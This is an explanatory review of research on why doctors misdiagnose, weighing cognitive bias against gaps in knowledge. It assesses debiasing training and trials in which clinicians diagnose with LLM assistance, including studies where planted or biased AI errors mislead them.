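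Pat Croskerry, an emergency medicine specialist and a leading advocate of teaching doctors about bias, objected in a letter to the journal, and Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2017) replied in *In Reply to Croskerry and to Patel and Bergl*. Croskerry and Campbell (2021) later set out fuller evidence in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*. They examined 30 serious misdiagnoses from two emergency departments, discussing each in depth with the doctor involved and looking for biases, gaps in knowledge and conditions such as fatigue. They counted 168 instances of bias, or five to six per case, with anchoring the most common, but only five definite gaps in knowledge. In one case, a resident apparently did not know that a normal chest X-ray does not rule out a pulmonary embolism.

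Croskerry and Campbell distinguish between not knowing about a disease and not considering it. The breathless man's doctor has known what a pulmonary embolism is since medical school, but didn't consider it for this patient. On this view, more teaching about clots wouldn't help the doctor, who needs to learn to think of them at the right moment.

But a doctor may know a disease well in general and still not know that it can appear in a particular form, as Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. Such a case then doesn't bring the disease to mind, and in a later interview this would look like a failure to consider a familiar diagnosis. A doctor who can lecture on clots may still be unsure which findings distinguish a clot from worsening heart failure in someone who already has a weak heart. Croskerry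 and Campbell's method would probably catch the resident's mistake about the X-ray but miss many of these subtler gaps in knowledge.

Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, argue that the trials were disappointing because biases are deeply rooted and a "casual or limited intervention" is unlikely to shift them. They expect training to work only if it is explicit, forceful and sustained, with several methods and lifelong maintenance. This is plausible, but it means that the failure of a 90-minute seminar barely tests their view.

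Teachers get conflicting advice about what causes diagnostic errors. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, gives knowledge the central role. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) disputes Norman's account, and *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) attributes errors largely to biases rather than to a lack of medical knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to a comparable degree.

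### Practice in telling diseases apart

If the right knowledge protects doctors from bias, teaching it should reduce bias without any mention of bias. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried this with 91 second-year residents in internal medicine at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. They randomly assigned each resident to practise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice (yellow skin and eyes).

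In a two-hour session, the residents diagnosed a series of written cases. For each case, they filled in a table of findings for and against their diagnosis and several alternatives, and marked the findings that pointed to only one disease. They then compared their tables with ones four specialists had completed, and underlined the distinguishing findings they had overlooked.

A week later, the residents took part in what they thought were two unrelated studies. In the first, they read several cases with a diagnosis attached and rated how likely it was to be correct. One of these cases was meant to bias their later diagnoses. It described either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, and each resident was randomly assigned one of the two. In the second study, everyone diagnosed the same six new patients. Three looked as if they had inflammatory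 bowel disease and three looked as if they had hepatitis, but all six had something else. A resident with availability bias would tend to diagnose the disease they had read about in the three patients who seemed to have it.

On those three patients, residents who had practised on the relevant diseases scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those who had practised on the other group scored 0.24. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.05 to 0.27. The residents with relevant practice also diagnosed the bait disease half as often, an average of 0.30 times across the three cases compared with 0.60. Mamede and colleagues concluded that the practice had counteracted the bias.

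We can check this conclusion on the other three patients, using the same kind of gap as in the triage example. Every resident had practised on one of the two groups of diseases, so we can regroup the published averages by whether the residents had practised on the diseases they were diagnosing.

| Average score (0 to 1) | No similar case beforehand | Similar case beforehand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
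| Had practised on these diseases | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Had not practised on them | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

A misleading recent case lowered the unprepared residents' scores by a third but hardly affected the prepared residents' scores. This difference would be expected if practice reduced the bias itself, but it could also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that practice could have done anything from increasing the drop in scores by 0.04 to reducing it by 0.28. The trial gives good evidence that practice helps when a recent case could mislead the doctor, but weaker evidence that it reduces the bias rather than improving diagnosis of these diseases in general. The trial also tested only one bias, in residents, a week after the session, and the prepared residents still scored only 0.40.

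In their second experiment, Mamede's group measured the knowledge of 62 residents in Rotterdam instead of teaching them. After a similar procedure with bait, the residents judged whether each of 24 findings belonged to a disease, with two seconds per finding. Mamede and colleagues then divided them into two groups by how well they recognised the distinguishing findings. Across four cases that resembled the bait, residents with less of this knowledge gave the bait disease as their answer 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for those with more. The difference was much smaller (0.61 and 0.52) when the residents had not seen a similar case beforehand.

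The two groups had similar experience and spent about the same time on each case, so the better-informed residents were probably not just thinking harder. Both groups took about four seconds longer when they had already seen a similar case, perhaps because they sensed a problem, but only the better-informed residents seem to have resolved it. The residents' knowledge was not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. Together, the two experiments still suggest that Croskerry is right that a recent case can mislead a doctor, and that Norman is right that knowledge protects against this.

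### Biases found in hindsight

Training based on past errors also assumes that someone can tell which biases caused them. Zwaan and colleagues found that doctors often disagree about this. They gave 37 physicians a list of biases and eight accounts of how another doctor had reached a diagnosis, and asked which biases they saw in each. The physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they had a particular interest in the subject.

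The cases were deliberately ambiguous, with two diagnoses about equally likely. EMOttawa gives the example of pain in the lower right abdomen that could come from appendicitis or from an abscess near the ovary. Half of the cases had an ending that implied the colleague's diagnosis was right, and the other half had one that implied it was wrong. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong, although the reasoning was the same. Individual biases came up 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision differently once the result is known.

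The physicians also did not agree on which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.000 to 0.044 for the individual biases.

This is a problem for Croskerry and Campbell, who knew that all 30 of their cases had ended in a misdiagnosis. They call the biases "probable", and argue that hindsight can help people learn if reviewers judge the facts objectively. But Zwaan's participants presumably tried to be objective too. Without some correctly diagnosed cases to compare, we can't tell how many of the 168 biases also occur when doctors are right. However, Zwaan and colleagues chose cases that did not illustrate any particular bias, so physicians might agree more about a clear example. The experiments with bait cases don't depend on hindsight,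 and they show that availability bias can cause errors.

Zwaan's result therefore suggests that reviews of past errors exaggerate how common bias is, but it doesn't mean that bias is imaginary. If bias causes fewer errors than those reviews imply, training can also prevent fewer. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly and biases cause a fifth of their errors, which is 8% of all cases. Even an excellent course that prevented half of the errors caused by bias would raise accuracy only to 64%.

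### Training that works outside medicine

Students in other fields do learn to avoid biases, at least on tests. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that measured how often students committed biases, students improved by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (0.14 to 0.39), enough to move an average student ahead of about 60% of an untrained group. All the studies had an unclear or high risk of methodological problems, and there was some sign that negative results had gone unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller.

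An improvement of 0.26 is close to the 0.20 that reviewers found for reasoning tools in the medical workplace. Most of the trials in clinicians could have missed an effect of this size, so medicine may differ less from other fields than it appears to.

A few studies outside medicine report much larger effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which Morewedge and colleagues used videos to teach people about six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. The improvement was more than one standard deviation, and it was still there two months later. In a 2019 field study, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge trained graduate students against confirmation bias, either before or after giving them a business case to solve, and didn't tell them that the case was a test. Students trained before the case were less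 likely to choose the worse solution that fitted their first hypothesis.

Bishop and colleagues followed 397 university students who took either a semester of critical thinking or other philosophy courses. The critical thinking teachers introduced each rule with an easy example, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once the students had agreed that a correlation does not prove a cause, they practised for the rest of the semester on harder cases, mixed with problems about other rules. The course reduced four of the five biases it covered by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least 16 months, on questions the students had not seen before. The students were not randomly assigned to the courses, but they took the same test at the start of the semester, and the researchers checked that the course had not simply made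 students more sceptical of everything.

These results make it hard to argue that people cannot learn to avoid biases or that they always forget the training within weeks. The poor results in medicine more likely come from the outcome that researchers measure. A student in Bishop's tests can answer correctly by remembering that money already spent should not affect a decision, but a doctor who remembers to distrust the triage note still has to find the clot. Swaryandini and colleagues likewise caution that improvement on targeted tasks may not lead to better decisions in real life.

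Students in these courses also practise more and get better feedback. Members of Swaryandini's team write in Springer Nature Communities' *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that educational games worked better than lectures, and that students needed to make decisions and find out immediately where they had gone wrong. An emergency doctor who sends a patient to a ward with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, but the residents in Brazil could compare every table with the specialists' version. This showed them which findings they had missed, which a simple "right" or "wrong" would not have done.

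Expertise may also matter, though few studies have directly compared beginners and experts. The students learned simple rules that they could apply almost everywhere. Doctors have years of experience in which the obvious diagnosis usually turned out to be correct, so a rule that makes them doubt it will often waste their time. The type of bias probably matters too. Swaryandini's team found that training barely reduced confirmation bias, despite the positive result in the business students. This is a problem for medicine, because a doctor who orders more heart tests after reading "heart failure" may be showing confirmation bias.

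These studies could support both Norman and Croskerry. Bishop's semester of practice is much closer to the sustained training Croskerry recommends than any seminar for medical students is. But the tests in these studies required little specialist knowledge, so they cannot show that such training would help a doctor who doesn't know which findings to look for. The University of Queensland (2025), where Swaryandini worked on the review, reports that teaching students about a range of biases helped most. This makes it less likely that courses for doctors fail just because they cover too many biases.

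### What to expect from AI advice

If doctors lack knowledge, an AI system that has it should help them. *Augmentation or erosion?* predicts this and adds that the support should help doctors tell competing diagnoses apart without giving them much more to think about. However, it notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. Mamede's experiments suggest that an LLM would be most useful if it explained which of the breathless man's findings fit a clot and not heart failure. The benefit should be greatest for doctors who know least about the disease, but they would also find it hardest to notice when the LLM was wrong.

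If Croskerry is right that doctors usually know the disease but fail to consider it, they should need much less help than if they lacked the knowledge. Showing "pulmonary embolism?" on the screen might be enough. An experiment could compare this bare suggestion with a full explanation. If the explanation added nothing, that would be evidence against the view that doctors miss diagnoses because they lack knowledge, at least for the cases and doctors tested.

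If doctors don't notice their own bias, they won't ask for advice when they need it most. The breathless man's doctor sees no puzzle and has no reason to open a chatbot. The AI would have to check every case and give its view unasked, even when the doctor feels sure. Hartigan and colleagues report that the most effective decision support runs automatically, at the time and place of the decision. If the blind spot is a large part of the problem, automatic advice should help more than the same advice on request. However, EMOttawa notes that doctors generally ignore computerised advice, and a system that comments on every patient could easily make this worse.

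If training fails because doctors struggle to apply a general lesson, AI has an obvious advantage because its advice is specific to the patient. But doctors might learn little that they could use elsewhere. Their accuracy would return to its old level when the system was switched off, unless its explanations also taught them to tell the diseases apart.

Hindsight bias matters mainly for how researchers measure the result. A panel that counts biases in doctors' notes would probably find fewer when the doctors used AI, simply because more of the diagnoses were correct.

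## Do doctors diagnose test cases better with AI, and are they less biased?

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested whether doctors diagnose better with GPT-4, one of the best models available at the time of the study in late 2023. The researchers recruited 50 American doctors in general specialties, 26 attendings (who practise independently) and 24 residents, and randomly gave half of them access to GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate.

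Each doctor had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. The vignettes had never been released, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Goh and colleagues also replaced telltale terms with plain descriptions. For example, "livedo reticularis" became a "purple, red, lacy rash". For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the whole answer.

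Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The team also had GPT-4 answer each case alone three times. Its median score was 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than that of doctors without GPT-4 after adjustment (confidence interval 2 to 30).

The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 8 points or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8.

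GPT-4's 92% mostly reflects how well it filled in the grid, not how often its diagnoses were right, because the final diagnosis earned only 2 of roughly 20 points. Most of the rest went to lists of possible diagnoses, findings and next steps, which an LLM can write out in full within seconds, while a doctor has to type them against the clock. Filling in such a grid is also a form of guided reflection, the method with the best record in the research on training. Both groups did it, which may have left GPT-4 less to add.

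Goh and colleagues suspect that doctors using GPT-4 scored so far below GPT-4 alone because of differences in prompting. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the whole case with all the questions. The doctors had no training in prompting and could use the chatbot however they liked, and 9 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used it at most once before. Doctors who used it more than once a month gained 5 points from access and the others lost half a point, but both confidence intervals were too wide to draw firm conclusions.

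It is also possible that doctors read the right answer and rejected it. We can't tell from the trial, because the doctors did not record a diagnosis before they consulted GPT-4. Goh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might help more if it pointed out the findings that don't fit a diagnosis. For the breathless man with a clot, it would need to show the doctor which findings heart failure doesn't explain, as well as listing pulmonary embolism.

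### Doctors who had learned to use an LLM

A team in Lahore ran a similar trial a year later with doctors who had first taken a course on AI, including how to use LLMs. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a far larger benefit. The team randomly assigned 60 doctors from several institutions in Pakistan to work with or without an LLM, and 58 finished. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Those with the LLM scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2).

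The researchers conclude that doctors need AI education, which may be true, but the trial didn't test it. Both groups had taken the course, so the results show only how access to an LLM affected trained doctors. Testing the course would have required a third group with the same LLM and no course. Comparing the result with Goh's doesn't show whether the course helped either, because doctors without an LLM scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in Goh's trial, which left much more room for improvement in Pakistan. The model used in Pakistan may also have been better.

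A third trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, fell between these two. In it, 92 American doctors worked through five cases, mostly deciding what to do next, such as whether to order a biopsy or wait. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (2.7 to 10.2). On the questions about diagnosis, the difference was 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0).

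All three trials also scored the LLM alone, so we can ask how much of its advantage the doctors managed to use.

| Points above doctors without an LLM | Doctors with an LLM | LLM alone | Share of the advantage used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 2 | 16 | about 1/8 |
| Lahore trial, diagnosis | 27.5 | about 39 | about 7/10 |
| GPT-4 trial of patient care | 6.5 | 7.3 | about 9/10 |

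The shares are rough because most of the estimates behind them have wide intervals. Still, doctors with an LLM did not score higher than the LLM alone in any of the trials. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 studies of medical AI, also found that AI often improved clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely did better than either could alone.

In the trial of patient care, doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. The researchers suggest that the conversation may have served as a "time out" in which the doctors thought again about the patient, which would make GPT-4 partly a cognitive forcing strategy. Thinking for longer probably isn't the main reason they did better, because they were still 5.4 points ahead after adjustment for time, and the residents whom Norman's group had asked to be careful took longer without becoming more accurate.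 The researchers propose testing this by adding a group that has to pause and consider alternatives without an LLM.

The length of the answers mattered more. Graders gave credit for correct points and took nothing off for wrong ones, so writing more could raise a score. Adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. Some of the improvement therefore came from longer answers, which may have been more thorough or just wordier.

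### The same cases twice

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the diagnoses of the same 42 orthopaedic doctors before and after they saw an LLM's advice. The researchers wrote 40 vignettes, each about a different rare disease that affects bones, joints or muscles. Three of the four models they tried each diagnosed 36 of the 40 correctly, and they chose one of these, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to advise the doctors.

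The doctors first diagnosed all 40 cases alone. Later the same day they diagnosed them again after seeing Claude's top diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale for each case. The researchers warned the doctors that the advice might be wrong. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the 27 doctors of intermediate rank and from 59% to 83% among the 15 senior ones.

With no control group, we can't credit Claude with the whole increase, because doctors might have improved in the second round without it. A doctor unsure between two diseases might have picked the wrong one in the first round and tried the other in the second. Doctors might also have thought about a hard case between rounds, or realised by the second round that every patient had something rare. Any resulting improvement would be counted as a benefit of AI. A control group that diagnosed the cases twice without advice would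 show how much accuracy rises anyway, and the researchers could subtract that from the result. Li and colleagues also name the same-day repetition as a reason for caution.

I would not expect a second look to explain most of the improvement, though.

In the experiment from Norman's review, residents who could revisit their cases changed very few diagnoses. At that rate, revisiting cases would add only a few points. Claude probably contributed something, but how much is uncertain.

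The comparison also favors Claude because Li's doctors could not look anything up in either round, whereas the doctors without GPT-4 in Goh's trial could use Google and UpToDate. A textbook of rare bone diseases might have given Li's doctors some of the same benefit.

The doctors did not always follow Claude's advice, even when it was right. Claude's first suggestion was correct in 90% of cases, but only 69% of the intermediate doctors' final answers were correct. At least 21% of their final answers were therefore wrong even though Claude had named the right disease. For the senior doctors, the figure is at least 7%.

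*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 28 doctors at a hospital in Chengdu. Each doctor diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first without help, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after reading its reasoning. Less experienced doctors became more accurate, but blood specialists did not improve significantly.

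This is roughly what we would expect if the LLM mainly supplies knowledge. The review of 52 studies also found that junior clinicians benefited more. In Li's study, junior and senior doctors gained about equally, but even the senior doctors had started at only 59%, so they presumably had plenty to learn too. But junior doctors may also be more willing to adopt an answer they can't check, and we can't tell from a higher score whether they gained knowledge or just adopted the LLM's answer.

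Yu and colleagues warn that doctors often failed to improve, or got worse, when the model's output was "biased", by which they mean only that its list left out the correct disease. The finding is therefore about the effect of wrong advice, not anchoring or any other systematic tendency in doctors' reasoning.

### What the pooled results add

Reviewers have tried to combine such studies into one estimate, and their results contradict each other less than they appear to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies published by June 2025, but only two of them measured any given kind of accuracy or score. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 doctors. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy*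 (2026) covers five randomised trials, all of older kinds of AI rather than LLMs. Four of the trials dealt with chest X-rays or similar images.

| Review and outcome | Studies | Average effect of AI | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, accuracy | 2 | 1.59 times as accurate | 0.08 to 32.74 times | includes no effect |
| Wang and colleagues, overall score | 2 | 4.88 points | 0.65 to 9.12 | −31.65 to 41.42 |
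| Tretow and colleagues, accuracy | 15 | 0.20 standard deviations | 0.12 to 0.29 | not given in the abstract |
| Review of older AI, accuracy | 5 | 0.18 standard deviations | 0.003 to 0.36 | −0.24 to 0.60 |

The estimate in Wang's first row is that doctors are 1.59 times as accurate with AI as without it, but the confidence interval runs from a twelfth as accurate to 33 times as accurate. The upper end is possible only if doctors alone get fewer than about 3% of cases right. With an interval this wide, we can learn almost nothing from the estimate.

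A prediction interval gives the range of effects we should expect in a new setting, with other doctors, cases and software. It is wider than the interval around the average effect because the true effect may differ between settings. In Wang's second row, the average benefit is above zero, but the prediction interval runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

The prediction interval is so wide because it is based on only two studies. The formula multiplies the uncertainty by 12.7 when there are two studies, instead of about 2 when there are many. With a multiplier of 2, the interval would run from about −1 to 11. The two studies are almost certainly Goh's diagnostic trial and the trial of patient care, because pooling their results of 2 and 6.5 points by a standard method reproduces the 4.88 and both of its intervals. Nobody has observed AI lowering doctors' scores by 32 points, but two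 studies can't show how much the effect varies. One of them was also mostly about treatment and testing, so 4.88 is not really an estimate for diagnosis.

Tretow's estimate is based on far more data, and its confidence interval is clearly above zero. But the effect is modest. It is the same size as reviewers found for checklists and other reasoning tools in the workplace, and smaller than the 0.38 for guided reflection. On these figures, LLMs had not yet outperformed the better earlier methods.

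But a standard deviation isn't the same size in every set of studies, and the trials behind the average had very different results. If scores in the Lahore trial varied about as much as Goh's team had assumed scores in their own trial would, the benefit in Lahore was roughly 1.7 standard deviations, compared with about 0.12 in Goh's trial. Tretow's search also ended in June 2025, so the 0.20 comes from studies of models that hospitals would now consider old.

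The review of older AI adds little evidence. If one trial is removed, the confidence interval for the review's average includes zero. The subgroup results are also hard to reconcile with the overall average. The four imaging trials average 0.38 and the fifth trial, with 58 doctors, found 0.02, so the fifth would need more than half the weight for the overall average to be 0.18.

### How good AI has become on its own

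The same delay affects comparisons between doctors and AI working alone. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. LLMs outperformed humans in only 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. About two thirds of the models in these studies came from OpenAI, and at least a quarter of the studies had a sample smaller than 30.

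A much stronger result came in October 2026, when Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The study used a simulation introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). In it, the doctor or AI has to ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis, whereas Goh's doctors received all the information at once. A separate language model holds the patient's file and reveals only what the doctor or AI requests. This is closer to clinical work, where a doctor who doesn't think of a clot won't order the test for one.

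According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. The doctors were generalists working alone, while specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. On more typical emergency cases, which make for a fairer comparison, the system still led by 80% to 47%.

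References alone made a 14-point difference on the hard cases. This supports the suspicion that Li's orthopaedic doctors, who had no references, would have improved with any good source of information.

MAI-DxO assigns five roles to the same model. One proposes and ranks diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third, the "challenger", looks for evidence against the diagnosis the others favour. The other two watch costs and check the work. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 without the roles concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, tested vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

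Researchers who reviewed some of the cases found that GPT-5 and the older o3 sometimes stayed with a first impression for too long, so models can evidently anchor too. The challenger works rather like a cognitive forcing strategy that runs on every case. In the 2025 version of the study, the whole system of roles raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points. This figure does not show how much the challenger contributed or whether it reduced anchoring. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the recent improvement came from stronger underlying models.

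Most trials of assisted doctors used much weaker models than these. Goh's trial is therefore weak evidence about the advice a doctor could get today, though it may still be useful evidence about how doctors treat advice. Microsoft's study did not test doctors who had the system's help. If the AI's and the doctors' accuracy rates on the hard cases applied to the same patients, the AI would be the one that was right in at least three quarters of the cases where only one of them was. A doctor who often overruled the AI would lose much of the benefit, but a doctor would have to overrule it sometimes to be more accurate than the AI alone.

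### Measuring bias itself

None of these results shows that doctors became less biased. The trials compared doctors' average scores with and without an LLM, but did not present the same case with and without a misleading cue. Goh's grid comes a little closer to measuring bias, because a doctor who has anchored on heart failure would probably list few findings against it. But a doctor can also copy those findings from GPT-4.

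Very few studies test for bias directly. The clearest example is the chest-pain trial in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, also by Goh and several of the same colleagues. It tested for bias related to race and sex, not anchoring. Fifty doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The script was always the same, but half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw a white man and the other half saw a Black woman. They answered four questions about risk, referral and treatment, and could change each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice.

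| Correct answers | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After GPT-4's advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

Accuracy rose by about 18 points in both groups, and the gap between them hardly changed. In the invented results for the breathless man, an AI that supplied knowledge without changing the bias produced this same pattern. The researchers described their result more favourably, concluding that AI improved decisions "without introducing or exacerbating" bias. Both descriptions fit the data, but only a smaller gap would have been evidence that AI reduced bias.

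The initial gap is also strange, since doctors did better with the Black woman. An earlier study with the same videos also found bias in doctors' answers, though not in this direction, and reduced it through crowdsourcing. The researchers wonder whether their doctors were more careful because someone was watching them on a video call, or whether this kind of bias is inconsistent. Jenkins and Youngstrom's trial, in which the child's race made no difference to the diagnosis, points towards the second explanation.

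Both groups received the same prepared advice on the first two questions and could chat freely with GPT-4 on the other two. If every doctor had adopted the prepared advice, the gap on the first two questions would have disappeared without any change in how doctors viewed the patient. The remaining gap suggests that many kept some of their own answers.

The doctors had to spot a subtle abnormality on an ECG, which some of them missed, while GPT-4 got a written description that named it. The researchers doubt this mattered much, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the abnormality. Even so, telling doctors about a finding they missed is a good way to raise accuracy and has no obvious effect on bias.

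This evidence is weak. It comes from one patient story and 25 doctors per version, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change in the gap. The trial also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that discusses the trial, says that AI's role in reducing doctors' bias "remains uncertain", which seems right.

AI advice could also widen such a gap if the model responds to the patient's race or sex. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* describes a test from May 2023 in which researchers gave 19 vignettes to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard and varied who the patient was. In one vignette, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, white men and white women, but not for Black women or for Hispanic men or women. But the researchers kept only the first response to each version,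 and LLMs often answer the same question differently each time, so some of the differences may have been due to chance. Both chatbots are also now long out of date.

A proper test of anchoring would need only about 200 doctors for an hour each. Goh's diagnostic trial collected 244 completed cases from 50 doctors, enough to detect an 8-point difference between the groups. Detecting an 8-point change in the gap between plain and misleading versions of a case would take about four times as many cases, or nearly 1,000, with each doctor completing five.

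## What happens to a doctor's diagnosis when the AI is wrong?

The doctors in these trials mostly received good advice, so their average scores are a poor guide to what happens when the AI is wrong. In Li's study, for example, a doctor who copied Claude's first suggestion every time would have had an excellent score. To find out how doctors treat bad advice, researchers can plant errors or separately analyse the cases where the AI makes its own mistakes.

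### Errors planted in half of the cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave doctors LLM output with planted errors. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so these doctors should have been better than most at spotting the errors.

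As in the Lahore trial, the doctors had 75 minutes for six vignettes. They were free to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) alongside their usual sources. For 22 randomly chosen doctors, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 received the recommendations unaltered. Three doctors scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps without knowing which group an answer came from.

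| | Errors in three of six cases | No planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 73.3% | 84.9% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 76.1% | 90.5% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the doctors in the first group named the right disease in about 90% of the cases with sound advice and 62% of those with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who didn't look at the advice couldn't be misled by it, so the drop in accuracy among those who did was probably closer to 40 percentage points than to 30.

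Qazi and colleagues conclude that the AI's errors lowered doctors' performance by causing automation bias. But they compared wrong advice with right advice, and doctors can do worse with wrong advice either because it leads them away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone or because it fails to help with a case they would have got wrong anyway. A doctor shows automation bias only if they could have done better from the other evidence. To estimate how often this happened, the trial would have needed a group without AI.

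Results from the missing group, doctors working without an LLM, could change the conclusion considerably. In the Lahore trial, such doctors scored only 43%. If Qazi's doctors would have done about as badly alone, then advice with errors in half of the cases still raised their scores by about 30 points. If they would have scored 80% alone, the flawed advice lowered their scores by about 7 points. The two trials may have differed in their cases and doctors, so the Lahore figure can't establish how Qazi's doctors would have scored alone.

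The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so it shows that doctors with 20 hours of training could still be misled by wrong advice, but not whether the training helped. Wrong advice might have harmed untrained doctors' diagnoses much more, or less if the course mainly made doctors more comfortable with ChatGPT.

The course had the same weakness as general lessons about bias, because a doctor who knows that LLMs make mistakes still has to work out which recommendation is mistaken. Warnings about the particular case may work better. In a follow-up with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, such warnings raised scores by 7.6 points.

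### Wrong advice compared with none

An earlier and much larger experiment did measure how clinicians performed without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood or enough carbon dioxide out of it, and saw each patient's chest X-ray. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was to be the cause.

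The participants worked through two vignettes without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had made systematically biased made them for the other three. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

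Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points (0.5 to 5.2), and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). Showing clinicians which parts of the image the model had used did not significantly reduce the loss. Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the two models, and about four fifths of that difference was a drop below the clinicians' unaided accuracy. On these figures, a system would lower overall accuracy if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased.

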